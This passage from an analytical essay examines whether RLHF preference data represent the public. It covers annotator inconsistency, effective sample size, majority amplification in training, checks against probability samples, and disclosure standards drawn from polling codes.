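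*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should check for non-attitudes, answers given without a real opinion, before deciding how to combine annotators' answers. It distinguishes non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and from measurement artifacts, such as a misread scale. Genuine preferences should stay much the same when a person sees the same item again or the same request reworded.

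PRISM allows a test of the first kind because some participants rated an identical response from the same model more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mostly because they saw no reason for anyone to have a strong view about a greeting or a simple fact. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a participant gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

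The classification is a matter of interpretation, as the researchers say. PRISM's participants compared responses from several models at the start of a conversation, so a greeting might have scored only 10 because another model's greeting was friendlier. The researchers also picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the 25 non-attitudes can't show how common non-attitudes are.

Their estimates of how common inconsistency is are also shaky. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those pairs involved the same response, and a person can reasonably score different responses differently. In an appendix that covers many more pairs, the rate is 55%.

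The second test used PluriHarms. It has no repeated prompts, but the researchers found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. Ratings within these pairs differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded in different technical terms. Wording clearly mattered to some people, but three pairs are too few to estimate how much it matters in general.

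A small test of actual preferences gives a better idea of the problem for chatbots. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, where coin flips would have given 50%. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each person has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it with probability p, the two choices agree with probability

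p² + (1 − p)²

which is 68% when p is 0.8. On that reading, people chose their usual favourite four times out of five. That is a real preference but a noisy one, and with so few people the estimate is uncertain.

People answer more consistently on some tasks than on others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again later in the opposite order. No repeated rating changed by more than one point. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, but the result suggests that people find it easier to be consistent when describing two responses than when saying which they like.

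Even a firm preference may reflect something other than the text. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compares fresh chatbot answers with stored answers replayed to later visitors. When voters picked a winner between a replayed answer and a fresh one, they chose the replayed answer only 22% of the time. The same text also received fewer thumbs-up and more thumbs-down when replayed. Votes collected inside a product may therefore reflect how people felt about the delivery as well as the answer.

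### Whether to remove inconsistent annotators

Removing people with unstable answers sounds like an obvious improvement, but it can change whose opinions the data represent. Ghafouri and colleagues tried it on PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated for each annotator

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

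They then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. They also simulated groups of five annotators and labelled each prompt harmful or not by majority vote. Their abstract reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of these labels. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 labels changed when the groups included only consistent annotators, and 11 changed when they included only inconsistent ones. The 18.6% appears to combine the two. A developer would keep only the consistent annotators, which changed 17 labels, or 11.3%. Some of those labels might have differed between any two halves of the pool.

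More seriously, this measure can reflect real differences between prompts as well as instability. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from mild to serious. Someone who rates them all 90 looks perfectly consistent, while someone who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 looks inconsistent but may have thought harder about each one. The second person's average is also lower, at 60, which could help explain why "inconsistent" annotators seemed more lenient. Removing them might remove people who draw distinctions and keep people who object to everything on a theme.

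Filtering out inconsistent annotators would probably not disturb the pool's match with the census, because race, gender, age, education, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency among 97 annotators. That group is too small to rule out small effects. Filtering could still shift the pool's opinions by several points.

People without settled views belong to the population too, so a developer who drops them should claim to represent only adults with stable preferences. Dropping weak preferences has a similar effect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on choices that annotators had marked "much better", which is reasonable for getting a clear signal but gives no weight to people who saw little difference. A developer could instead let annotators say that they have no preference, and report how many did. Repeating a few comparisons for everyone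 would also show how stable the answers are without removing anybody.

### Many judgments from the same people

Preference datasets usually contain far more judgments than people. In Community Alignment, 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons, about 65 each. Someone who likes warm responses will tend to keep choosing them, so a developer learns less about the public from that person's 65th choice than from the first choice of a new person.

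Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of judgments by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of judgments per person and r is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. If r is 0, a person's answers are no more alike than those of strangers, and every judgment counts in full. If r is 1, everyone repeats the same answer and only the number of people matters. The formula comes from the variance of one person's average. If each judgment has variance σ², adding up m of them gives m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of rσ², so the average has a variance of σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m instead of σ²/m.

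With r at 0.05, Community Alignment's divisor is about 4.2, and the effective sample size is about 56,000. With r at 0.3, the divisor is about 20 and the effective size about 12,000. The same calculation for two other datasets shows how much the number of people matters:

| Dataset | Comparisons | People | Effective size, r = 0.05 | Effective size, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH | 169,352 | 115 | 2,300 | 380 |
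| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 14,600 | 4,400 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 56,000 | 12,000 |

PRISM has about a sixth as many comparisons as HH but a much larger effective size. These effective sizes assume that everyone contributed equally, so they are too high for all three datasets, especially HH, where 28 people supplied most of the preferences. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Like Kish's formula for weights, this formula does not account for bias.

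Collecting more judgments from the same people soon adds little, because the effective size cannot exceed the number of people divided by r. If r is 0.3, Community Alignment's limit is about 12,010, and the dataset has nearly reached it. Spreading the same 233,319 comparisons over 20,000 people would give an effective size of about 56,000. Collecting many judgments from each person has other uses, such as learning what an individual likes.

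The right value of r depends on the question. It will be high for a taste that people apply to everything, such as a dislike of long answers, and low for unrelated factual questions. A low value isn't necessarily a good sign, because people who answer at random also have an r of zero.

Prompts cause the same problem. The participants in Meta's survey made about 300,000 choices, but on only 60 prompts. Suppose the share of people who prefer warmth varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Even if the 60 prompts had been a random sample of everyday questions, the average would have a margin of error of about 3.8 points, and recruiting more people would not reduce it.

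### How training can erase a minority

A developer who has measured a 60/40 split correctly can still produce a chatbot that nearly always gives the majority's answer. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out why. The last step of RLHF includes a penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point. The strength of the penalty is a number called β. When training has fully succeeded, the odds that the model gives response A instead of response B are

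starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the share of people who prefer A. The reason is that the standard reward model sets the gap between the two scores at the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and training divides this gap by β. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the public's odds to the 10th power or higher.

If the model starts out equally likely to give either response and β is 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's response 98% of the time. With an 80/20 split, it does so 99.9999% of the time. Direct preference optimization has the same ideal result. Real training pushes toward this ideal but doesn't reach it exactly, and a model that starts out strongly inclined to one response may keep giving it.

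It also shows how a modest sampling error can become a large difference in behaviour. In the earlier example, 49% of adults preferred response A, but the estimate from a panel with too many frequent AI users was 58%. If β is 0.1 and the starting odds are even, a model trained on the correct figure would give response A 40% of the time, while one trained on the panel's figure would give it 96% of the time.

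Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the method's penalty into two parts: one controls how varied the responses are, and the other keeps the model close to its starting point. With the right settings, a model that began with even odds would give the two responses 60% and 40% of the time. In practice, they found that quality suffered before the model reached exact proportions, so they recommend a compromise. They also note that some amplification of the majority can be useful. Annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's HH data, and if much of that disagreement is random error, following the majority removes it.

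Matching the public's proportions would not necessarily please more people. If a chatbot picks the warm style at random 60% of the time, whoever is asking, the chance that a user gets the style they prefer is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

A chatbot that is always warm suits 60% of people. Variety is more useful when people want to see a range of views or can ask again and get a different answer.

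How much the minority loses also depends on whether they find the majority's choice acceptable, which a forced comparison doesn't record. Chua and colleagues asked twenty Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so a method that keeps only the most popular one would discard an answer that most judges approved of. The researchers see this as evidence of several valid cultural perspectives. In one of their examples, Malaysia's independence dates from 1957 or 1963, depending on whether one means the Federation of Malaya or the larger country formed later. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if those approvals had been distributed at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The result may mostly reflect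 that people are fairly easy to satisfy. If so, many of the 40% who prefer a blunt chatbot might find a warm one acceptable.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that chatbots should adapt to each user instead of seeking a single answer for everyone, because averaging suppresses minority tastes and the losses add up across different qualities. If formality, detail and tone each divide the public 60 to 40, independently of one another, a chatbot that follows the majority on all three will fully suit only 22% of its users. Adapting to individuals would require reliable evidence of what each person wants, which is hard to get when the same person may choose differently three days later.

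## How to test whether a pool supports its claim

When a developer reports that 55% of its annotators preferred the warm response to the blunt one, readers may take the figure to describe only those annotators or all adults in the country. The two claims need different evidence. A comparison with the census can show that a pool has the right mix of ages, but not that its members share the public's preferences. To support a claim about the public, the developer needs preference data from outside the pool, for example from a probability sample given the same task.

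### Four claims in order of strength

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| These annotators preferred the warm response | Real people made the choices and mostly repeat them when asked again | Many choices came from chatbots, or depended on which response appeared first |
| Men, women and every age group took part | A count of participants in each group, with some check on identity | A listed group has no members, or its members lied about belonging to it |
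| The sample matches US adults on age, sex and region | A comparison with census totals for all three | A clear gap on any of the three |
| 55% of US adults prefer the warm response, give or take 3 points | A probability sample gives a similar figure for the same task | A good probability sample gives a figure well outside that range |

Each claim needs its own evidence, because support for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one, and a pool that fails the weaker claim may still support the stronger one. The Xbox sample, for example, differed greatly from the electorate but gave a good estimate after weighting.

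*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes only a limited claim about the PRISM sample it analyses, describing it as more representative than those of many alignment studies but not globally representative. Anthropic makes the strongest kind of claim in its Public Record survey, but the survey's quotas and weights support only the claim that the sample matches the census on five traits.

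Other people can also overstate a claim when they repeat it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes Community Alignment as a preference dataset with 15,000 participants recruited on YouGov. Those people took Meta's separate survey, so a reader of the review would wrongly think the dataset's sample was matched on education and region.

### Questions with known answers

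An inexpensive test is to ask annotators some questions that a trusted survey has already asked the public, then compare the answers. Some of the questions should be unrelated to the quotas, since a pool with an age quota will match the public on age even if its members are unusual in other ways.

Pew Research Center runs an annual survey partly to supply such benchmarks. SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)* gives political and religious affiliation as examples. According to Pew's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026), SSRS wrote to 19,860 randomly chosen households and got 5,511 completed interviews, a response rate of 30%. Nearly half of the participants answered on paper, so the survey reached people who might never join an online panel. The survey's margin of error is 1.8 percentage points.

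Questions about AI are especially useful for testing annotators. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 members of its probability panel and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure, and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* reports another Pew figure, that 51% do not use chatbots. Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 adults in March which AI services they had used, in a survey with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

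The developer should copy each question's wording exactly, including the answer options. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did so on each of the two attitude questions. Without that option, more people would choose the other answers, and a sound pool might appear to fail. The developer should also ask the questions close to the date of the original survey, because AI use may change within months. Even a simple random sample of 3,000 annotators could give a result that differs from the Ipsos figure by up to about 2.8 points by chance alone.

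Suppose 75% of the annotators use chatbots, compared with about half of adults. The pool doesn't represent adults on chatbot use, but its estimate of how many people prefer warmth could still be right if users and non-users prefer it at the same rate. The developer can check this by comparing the two groups within the pool. If 60% of users prefer warmth but only 40% of non-users do, the pool's figure is 55%, and weighting the groups to match their shares of the adult population would lower it to about 50%.

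Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose that half of the annotators are non-users, as in the population, but that these non-users were curious enough about chatbots to accept the task. If 54% of them prefer warmth, compared with 40% of all non-users, the developer will find

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 54% = 57%

when the true figure is 50%. The pool would have passed on chatbot use with a perfect score.

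A pool can also pass a benchmark by luck. Before Mercer screened out bogus respondents, two errors nearly cancelled out and the election estimate looked accurate. A developer should therefore ask several benchmark questions on different subjects and decide in advance which to use for weighting. A pool weighted to match a benchmark will always pass on that question, so only the other questions can test the pool.

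### The same task for a probability sample

A more direct test is to give some of the preference tasks to a probability sample of the population and compare its answers with the pool's. Both groups should see the same prompts, responses and instructions, with the order of the responses randomized. Otherwise a difference could come from the task instead of the people.

In a typical national poll, AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,133 adults in February, with a margin of error of 4.0 points, about what a simple random sample of 600 would give. If 55% of 3,000 annotators prefer warmth and 49% of a probability sample like AP-NORC's do, the difference is six points with a margin of error of about 4.4, so the annotators' figure is probably too high.

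If the probability sample gave 52%, the three-point difference could be chance. But the data would also fit any bias from about −1 to +7 points, so they would not show that the pool was accurate. Asking each person to make more comparisons would reduce the margin of error. With 16 comparisons each, and a correlation of 0.3 between one person's choices, the margin for the average across all 16 would fall from 4.0 points to about 2.3. Claims about small groups are still hard to test because the margins are larger. The same AP-NORC poll had a margin of 9.0 points for its 214 political independents and others without a party.

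Members of a probability panel can handle a short visual task. *Baseline Exposure to Common Data Visualization Types Among the U.S. Adult Population* (2026) gave members of AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability panel, 16 questions about charts. Of 1,173 participants, five skipped every question and 61 skipped at least one. Comparing two chatbot responses takes more reading than looking at a chart, so more people might skip it. About 7% of AmeriSpeak's members don't take part online, and listening to two long responses over the telephone would be a different task from reading them.

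The probability sample may be biased too. NORC multiplies the rates at each stage to get a cumulative response rate. In NORC's *AmeriSpeak Teen Omnibus*, for a survey in 2025, the calculation is

26.3% recruited × 78% retained × 50.1% completed = 10.3%

The three probability panels in Pew's 2021 comparison had cumulative response rates of only 3% to 7%, according to *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*. If people who dislike chatbots avoid panels of every kind, a preference pool and a probability panel could agree and both be wrong. But members of a general panel joined to answer questions on many subjects, so their views on chatbots probably had less influence on their decision to join.

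#### Cost and fatigue

A new probability sample is expensive and slow. For Pew's 2026 reference survey, SSRS put $2 in each of the 19,860 first letters and paid $10 to everyone who took part. These payments come to about $95,000, or $17 per interview, not counting the $5 bills in later letters, printing, postage and staff. The fieldwork took more than four months.

Using an existing panel spreads the cost of recruitment over many surveys. NORC surveys about 1,000 adults every two weeks, with several clients sharing the cost. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) says that probability panels still cost significantly more than opt-in panels but produce markedly better data.

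That paper also examines how people's experience of one survey affects whether they answer the next invitation. Panel operators must recruit another household to replace a member who leaves, so they may be reluctant to run a task as long as PRISM's. A developer could instead divide 200 comparisons among 1,000 members, giving each person ten at random. About 50 people would judge each pair. That is enough to compare the two samples' averages but not to settle any one pair, because the margin of error for a single pair would be at least 14 points.

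#### Whether anyone has done it

No alignment project appears to have published preference data from a probability sample. Neither PRISM nor Zhang and colleagues used one, and Anthropic's Public Record measured attitudes to AI, not choices between responses.

Alignment researchers use probability surveys in other ways. *AlignSurvey* (2025) takes 411,174 records from Pew's panel and three other large surveys to train models. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) compares a model's predictions with Pew panel members' answers to 20 questions on subjects such as savings and debt. Such work can show how well a model predicts survey answers, but a model could predict them perfectly and still write responses that the public dislikes.

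Sample size does not explain the gap. One wave of NORC's shared survey includes about two-thirds as many people as all of PRISM, and a developer needs only a subset of the tasks for a comparison.

### Blending a small probability sample with a large pool

A developer who has paid for a probability sample can also use it to correct the opt-in pool. In the earlier panel, 60% of members use AI often and 58% prefer response A. If a probability sample as precise as the AP-NORC poll puts the true share of frequent users at 30%, with a margin of 3.7 points, weighting the large pool to 30% gives the correct 49% for response A.

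Frequent users and everyone else differ by 30 points in their preference, so an error of 3.7 points in the target would move the estimate by only

0.037 × 30 = 1.1 points

The probability sample alone would have estimated support for A with a margin of error of about 4 points. The blended estimate is therefore more precise, provided that frequent users in the pool have the same preferences as frequent users elsewhere, and that the same is true of everyone else.

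NORC sells a more elaborate version called TrueNorth. According to NORC (2023), version 2.0 first uses an algorithm to find which questions shared by both samples best identify similar people. It then matches every opt-in participant with at least one similar person in the probability sample. NORC treats people in the probability sample who have no match as the kind of people the opt-in panel misses.

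In the calibration step, NORC uses the matched people and the opt-in participants to estimate how likely each kind of person was to join the opt-in sample, and gives less weight to the kinds that were more likely to join. It separately weights the full probability sample to census figures, then combines the two sets of weights. So people without an opt-in match affect the result only through the probability sample.

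Kott and Ridenhaur's *Creating Statistically-Defensible Calibrated Weights for a Blended Sample* explains that a related method assumes variables known for both samples can predict who joins the opt-in sample. If people who like warmth are more likely to join than others who gave the same answers to every shared question, the blended result will still be biased. But the method has an advantage over weighting to a census, because a developer can choose what to ask both samples, including questions about attitudes to AI and even some of the preference tasks.

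NORC reports that version 2.0 cut bias by a factor of 4.5 across four case studies. Its chart labels the measure as squared bias, so the typical error may have fallen by only a little more than half. The loss of precision was modest, with an effective sample size of about 625 for every 1,000 people, compared with 770 after simple weighting. In an abstract, Clapp, Yan and Huang report that version 3.0 consistently reduces bias by half or more. These are NORC's tests of its own product, and independent tests would be more convincing.

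NORC used TrueNorth in its 2025 survey of teenagers, which combined 723 members of its panel with 304 opt-in participants. NORC reported a margin of error of 4.43 percentage points but acknowledged that statisticians have no agreed way to calculate one when a sample includes volunteers.

### How much bias would reverse the result

A developer with no probability sample can still ask how strong the remaining selection bias would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose that after weighting, 55% of 3,000 annotators prefer warmth and 45% prefer bluntness. A bias of five points would mean that the public is evenly split, and anything larger would reverse the majority. If opinion is evenly split, a pool will record 55/45 when people who like warmth are

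55 / 45 = 1.22

times as likely to take part as people who like bluntness. In Meng's identity, with 260 million adults, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.0003. A 60/40 result would require a ratio of 1.5, and a 52/48 result only 1.08.

These numbers may be easier to judge in terms of a trait that the weights left out. Suppose the share of people who enjoy new technology is 25 percentage points higher in the pool than in the population, and these people are 20 points more likely than others to prefer warmth. The pool then overstates the preference for warmth by 0.25 × 20 = 5 points. A developer who finds this plausible should not claim that a majority prefers warmth.

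The statisticians Roderick Little, Rebecca Andridge and their colleagues have developed measures that tie this kind of analysis to data. Andridge (2024), in *When "Representative" Surveys Fail*, explains the version for yes-or-no questions. The researcher uses the sample to predict people's answers from traits such as age and education, then calculates the average of this prediction, called a proxy, for both the sample and the population. If the sample's average is higher than the population's, the sample's share of "yes" answers is probably too high as well.

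The size of the correction depends on a number, φ, that nobody can estimate from the sample. If φ is 0, participation depends on the proxy but not on the answer itself, and ordinary adjustment would remove the bias. If φ is 1, participation depends only on the answer. Andridge suggests trying 0, 0.5 and 1.

In the model, each person has an underlying leaning towards warmth, which follows a bell curve, and chooses the warm response when the leaning is above zero. A share of 55% puts the average leaning at 0.126 standard deviations. If the pool is a tiny part of the population and the proxy varies equally in both, the population's average leaning is

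0.126 + d × (φ + (1 − φ)c) / (φc + (1 − φ))

where c is the correlation between the proxy and the leaning in the pool, and d is the population's average proxy minus the pool's, in standard deviations. Suppose the developer starts from an unweighted 55%, c is 0.4 and d is −0.15. The estimates are:

| Taking part depends on | φ | Adults who prefer warmth | Bias in the 55% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
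| The proxy only | 0 | 52.6% | 2.4 points |
| The proxy and the preference equally | 0.5 | 49.0% | 6.0 points |
| The preference only | 1 | 40.2% | 14.8 points |

The majority disappears when φ reaches about 0.4. If participation depends mainly on the traits in the proxy, but not otherwise, the developer could honestly report that most adults prefer warmth.

#### How well the measures work

Andridge applied the method to the two large surveys that overestimated COVID-19 vaccination. The method identified the direction of the bias in every wave, and its intervals always contained the true figure, while the surveys' own intervals did so only twice. The method's intervals were much wider despite the huge samples, which seems right given how little information the surveys had about people who didn't respond. In simulations, Boonstra (2021) found that related measures tracked the true bias better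 than other diagnostics.

Hammon and Zinn (2025) independently tested the method in *Validating an Index of Selection Bias for Proportions in Non-Probability Samples*. They treated 10,963 respondents to a German survey as a population and used as their sample the 3,381 who used the internet privately and were strongly interested in politics. For eight of ten questions, the range from φ = 0 to φ = 1 contained the true bias. For example, the sample overstated voting by 8.6 points, which was within the range of 1.9 to 19.3.

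Hammon and Zinn then tried the method on a real opt-in sample recruited through German websites. Standard demographics correlated at about 0.15 with people's political opinions, well below the 0.3 or 0.4 that the method's developers recommend. In the warmth example, a correlation of 0.15 would give estimates ranging from 19% to 54%, which is too wide to be useful. They found better predictors by adding questions about money and migration, but their intervals were still very wide because the sample differed so much from the population.

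The method can also miss bias. In the test with a known population, it did not detect the bias in the share of people with children, even though the proxy predicted parenthood well. The sample and the population had almost the same average proxy value, so the method made almost no correction. Quotas can create the same problem. If a developer fills quotas for age, sex and ethnicity and builds the proxy from those three traits alone, d will be close to zero, and the estimate will stay near 55% whatever the value of φ. The proxy therefore needs traits that the quotas did not control, such as AI use or attitudes to technology, with population figures from a survey like Pew's.

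Comparisons between groups, such as young and old, need their own analysis. *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) extends the measures to regression coefficients, which can express differences between groups.

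## What should be disclosed

A reader can check the claim that 55% of adults prefer the warm response only if the developer publishes how it got the figure. Pollsters have long had rules about what to publish, and most of these rules apply to preference data with little change.

### AAPOR's code

AAPOR amended its code in June 2026. Only its members pledge to follow the code, but AAPOR considers the underlying principles to apply to anyone who does survey research. It defines survey research as systematically collecting and analysing information about people's behaviour, thinking or attitudes. Asking 3,000 people which of two chatbot responses they prefer fits that definition.

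Under the rule most relevant to representativeness, members who generalise from a sample to a population may make only claims that are "warranted by the sampling frames and other methods employed". For example, a developer that hired 3,000 people through an online platform could report what 55% of them chose, but to write "55% of adults", it would have to explain why the platform's members can represent all adults. PRISM's "statistical guarantee of representativeness" would break this rule.

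AAPOR also lists what members must publish with their results, preferably in one place. The list includes the sponsor, the dates, the exact questions and any instructions to participants. Members must state whether the sample is a probability sample, a non-probability sample, AI-generated or a mixture, and name the company that supplied it. They must describe any quotas, eligibility rules and payments. If they weighted the data, they must give the variables they used and the source of the population figures.

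Some of these rules require members to say so if they did not weight their data or check its quality. Without such rules, a reader can't tell whether a developer that doesn't mention duplicate accounts found none or didn't check for them.

AI developers may find the rule on precision the hardest to follow. Members must report a margin of error for a probability sample. For a non-probability sample, they may report a measure of precision only if they define it, describe the model behind it in detail and explain how they validated the model's assumptions. Otherwise they must state that they are not reporting a measure of precision and explain what that may mean for conclusions about the population.

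For a result of 55% among 3,000 annotators, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, but it assumes that the developer drew the annotators at random. Under the code, a developer with an opt-in pool could not report that margin without describing the model behind it and the model's assumptions. The same would apply to Anthropic's 0.6-point margin for its Public Record survey, whose participants came from YouGov's panel.

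#### The gap on coverage

AAPOR requires members who use a probability sample to describe any part of the target population that their design leaves out. It doesn't require this for a non-probability sample. Members who use an opt-in panel must describe where the panelists came from, but they have to provide details such as household coverage only if somebody asks, and then within 30 days. If they don't know, they must say so.

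AAPOR may have made this distinction because an opt-in panel has no frame drawn from the population, which makes coverage hard to calculate. But users of annotator pools need to know about coverage most of all, and a developer can usually name many of the groups that had no chance of taking part. These include people who are offline, don't speak the required language, or never joined the platform.

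A developer can also publish how many members the platform has in each group. Kirk and colleagues did this for PRISM, so readers know that its African quota could include only people in South Africa.

#### Participants and coders

AAPOR has separate rules for human coders, people who sort material into categories for a researcher. Its members must report how many coders they used and whether they measured agreement between them. If asked, they must also describe how the coders were trained and supervised.

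A developer should state whether its annotators worked as coders, for example by checking the dose of a medicine, or as participants, by saying which response they liked. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether 63% agreement among annotators reflects careless work or a divided public.

### Reporting the use of AI

The 2026 code defines participants as human beings. Researchers must identify any AI-generated responses and should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data that come mainly from AI. They must also report the number of human responses. If a model made 80,000 of a developer's 100,000 comparisons, the developer would have to report that people made 20,000.

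The new rules on AI follow proposals from a task force that AAPOR commissioned. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers disclose when AI interviewed people, answered questions or analysed data, and whether a human checked its work. It doesn't recommend reporting the number of AI "respondents", because one model can produce any number of answers and the count is a poor measure of quality.

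They generally exempt AI that helps to write questions, on the grounds that readers can inspect the finished questionnaire. This reasoning works for a poll with 20 questions. A preference dataset may contain thousands of prompts and several responses to each, many of them written by AI, and a company may never release them. Even if it does, a reader would struggle to work out from 1,000 prompts which subjects the AI that wrote them had been told to avoid. Developers should therefore report how AI produced the prompts and responses.

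The task force's optional list is a good guide to what that report should contain. It includes the model's name and version, the dates of use, the instructions it received, and settings such as how random its output was. If a vendor's tool doesn't show some of this, researchers should report what they can and explain what is missing.

These disclosures don't cover annotators who secretly consult a chatbot, because the developer doesn't know who they are. The developer can still report whether it banned AI use, how it looked for violations and how many annotators it removed.

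### Other standards for polls

Members of the British Polling Council must publish details of their polls or provide them on request within two working days. According to the council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*, these details include the full sampling and weighting procedures and the exact questions in the order people answered them. Members must also give both weighted and unweighted figures for every variable used in weighting, which lets readers see how much the weighting changed the makeup of the sample.

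The Council also has a rule against selective publication. A client may keep a poll private, but if it releases some results, the polling company must release any others that cast doubt on them. The rule can work even against a powerful client. In 2021 a British minister quoted one finding from a member company's survey for a government department. The British Polling Council's *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025) and the earlier minutes published with them record that the Council's president wrote to the department, which then released its results on other questions about the same subject.

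AI developers could disclose every preference comparison they run, including those they don't announce. Suppose a company privately compares its chatbot with a rival's on ten kinds of task, and most people prefer the rival's on nine. If the company announces only that most people prefer its chatbot for writing emails, readers won't learn about the other nine results, even if it publishes full details of the email comparison.

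Polls of voting intention must also carry a statement about uncertainty, which the Council bases on the errors of past polls. According to the statement, there is a nine in ten chance that a party's true support is within four points of the estimate. The equivalent margin from sampling theory alone would be about 2.6 points for a random sample of 1,000. AI developers can't yet produce such a statement because no election reveals what the public thinks of a chatbot. They would first have to compare many annotator pools with probability samples.

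At the January 2025 meeting, the Council's officers said that its rules had failed to keep pace with events. One member later asked in writing that any new draft consider AI and what companies should disclose about the source of their panel data.

The ICC/ESOMAR code (2025), an international code for market and social research that more than 60 associations recognise, partly fills AAPOR's gap on coverage. It requires researchers to be open about gaps in how they represent the population, whether or not they used a probability sample, though this duty is mainly to the client. A separate rule requires that the public receive enough information about the data source, sampling and method to assess the conclusions, in a form ordinary readers can understand. Neither rule specifies which figures to publish, so a developer could comply with a vague sentence about "hard-to-reach groups".

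Under ISO 20252, an international standard for research companies, an outside body audits a company's procedures, including how it runs its panels, and can certify that they meet the standard. This offers some protection against a company that describes good procedures but doesn't follow them. But certification applies to the company's procedures, so it doesn't establish that any particular sample represents a population.

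Some news organisations go further and refuse to report certain polls. According to *ABC News' polling methodology and standards* (Langer, 2025), the American broadcaster requires a probability sample in nearly all cases. It may accept a mixture of probability and opt-in samples if the researchers combined them properly, but not fully opt-in samples. It also requires the questionnaire and complete results, even for proprietary research.

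PRISM, Community Alignment, and the YouGov surveys for Meta and Anthropic would all fail this standard. A newsroom can be strict because it has other polls to report. But no developer appears to have published preference data from a probability sample, so the same rule would currently leave no data to report on what the public wants from chatbots. It would also have excluded the Xbox polls, which were accurate after adjustment. A developer could still reasonably apply the ABC standard to its strongest claims, and describe an opt-in pool without calling it nationally representative.

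### Documentation for AI datasets

AI researchers have their own formats for describing data. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, a set of questions for dataset makers to answer. The questions cover why they created the dataset, how they collected and cleaned it, how much they paid crowdworkers, and what it should be used for. If the data are a sample from a larger set, the makers should say whether the sample is representative and how they verified this.

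Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in the same year, specifically for language data. These describe the people who wrote or spoke the language and, separately, the annotators, including their age, gender, ethnicity, native language and relevant training. This separation suits preference data because the people who wrote the prompts may differ from those who judged the responses.

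Both formats are more useful than a poll's methods note for explaining where text came from and how others may use it, but less useful for judging whether volunteers represent a population. A developer could complete either one without reporting how many people declined the task or how the annotators compare with the public beyond demographics.

The EU's AI Act requires less detail about annotators. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, is organised by source, such as public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and AI-generated data. It was designed largely to help people such as copyright holders protect their rights. It has no heading for the people who chose between responses, so a company could complete it without disclosing how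 many there were.

### A disclosure list for preference data

The table below combines the polling rules with items that ordinary polls don't need. The last column applies these items to Meta's Community Alignment dataset, based on Zhang and colleagues' paper describing the dataset.

| Item | What a developer should publish | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' job | Whether they gave their own preferences, applied the developer's rules or supplied expertise | Own preferences |
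| Target population | Country, age, language and AI use | Users of generative AI in five countries |
| Sample and supplier | Probability or opt-in, and the vendor's name | A data-labelling platform, not named; sample type not stated |
| Coverage | Who could not take part, and how many members the platform has in each group | Notes the lack of people without English; no figures for the platform |
| Participation | How many people in each group were invited, started and finished | Describes problems by group; no figures |
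| Quotas and weights | Each target, its source and the remaining gap | Traits and approximate gaps; targets not printed |
| Pay and dates | Rates and dates for each wave | Both, with pay as a range |
| Instructions | The full text | Full text |
| Prompts | Who or what wrote them, how the developer chose them and which subjects it excluded | All three |
| Responses | Models, instructions, settings and order on screen | Model and instructions; no randomness setting or order |
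| Judgments | Number per person and per prompt | Median and maximum per person; number of prompts with at least ten annotators |
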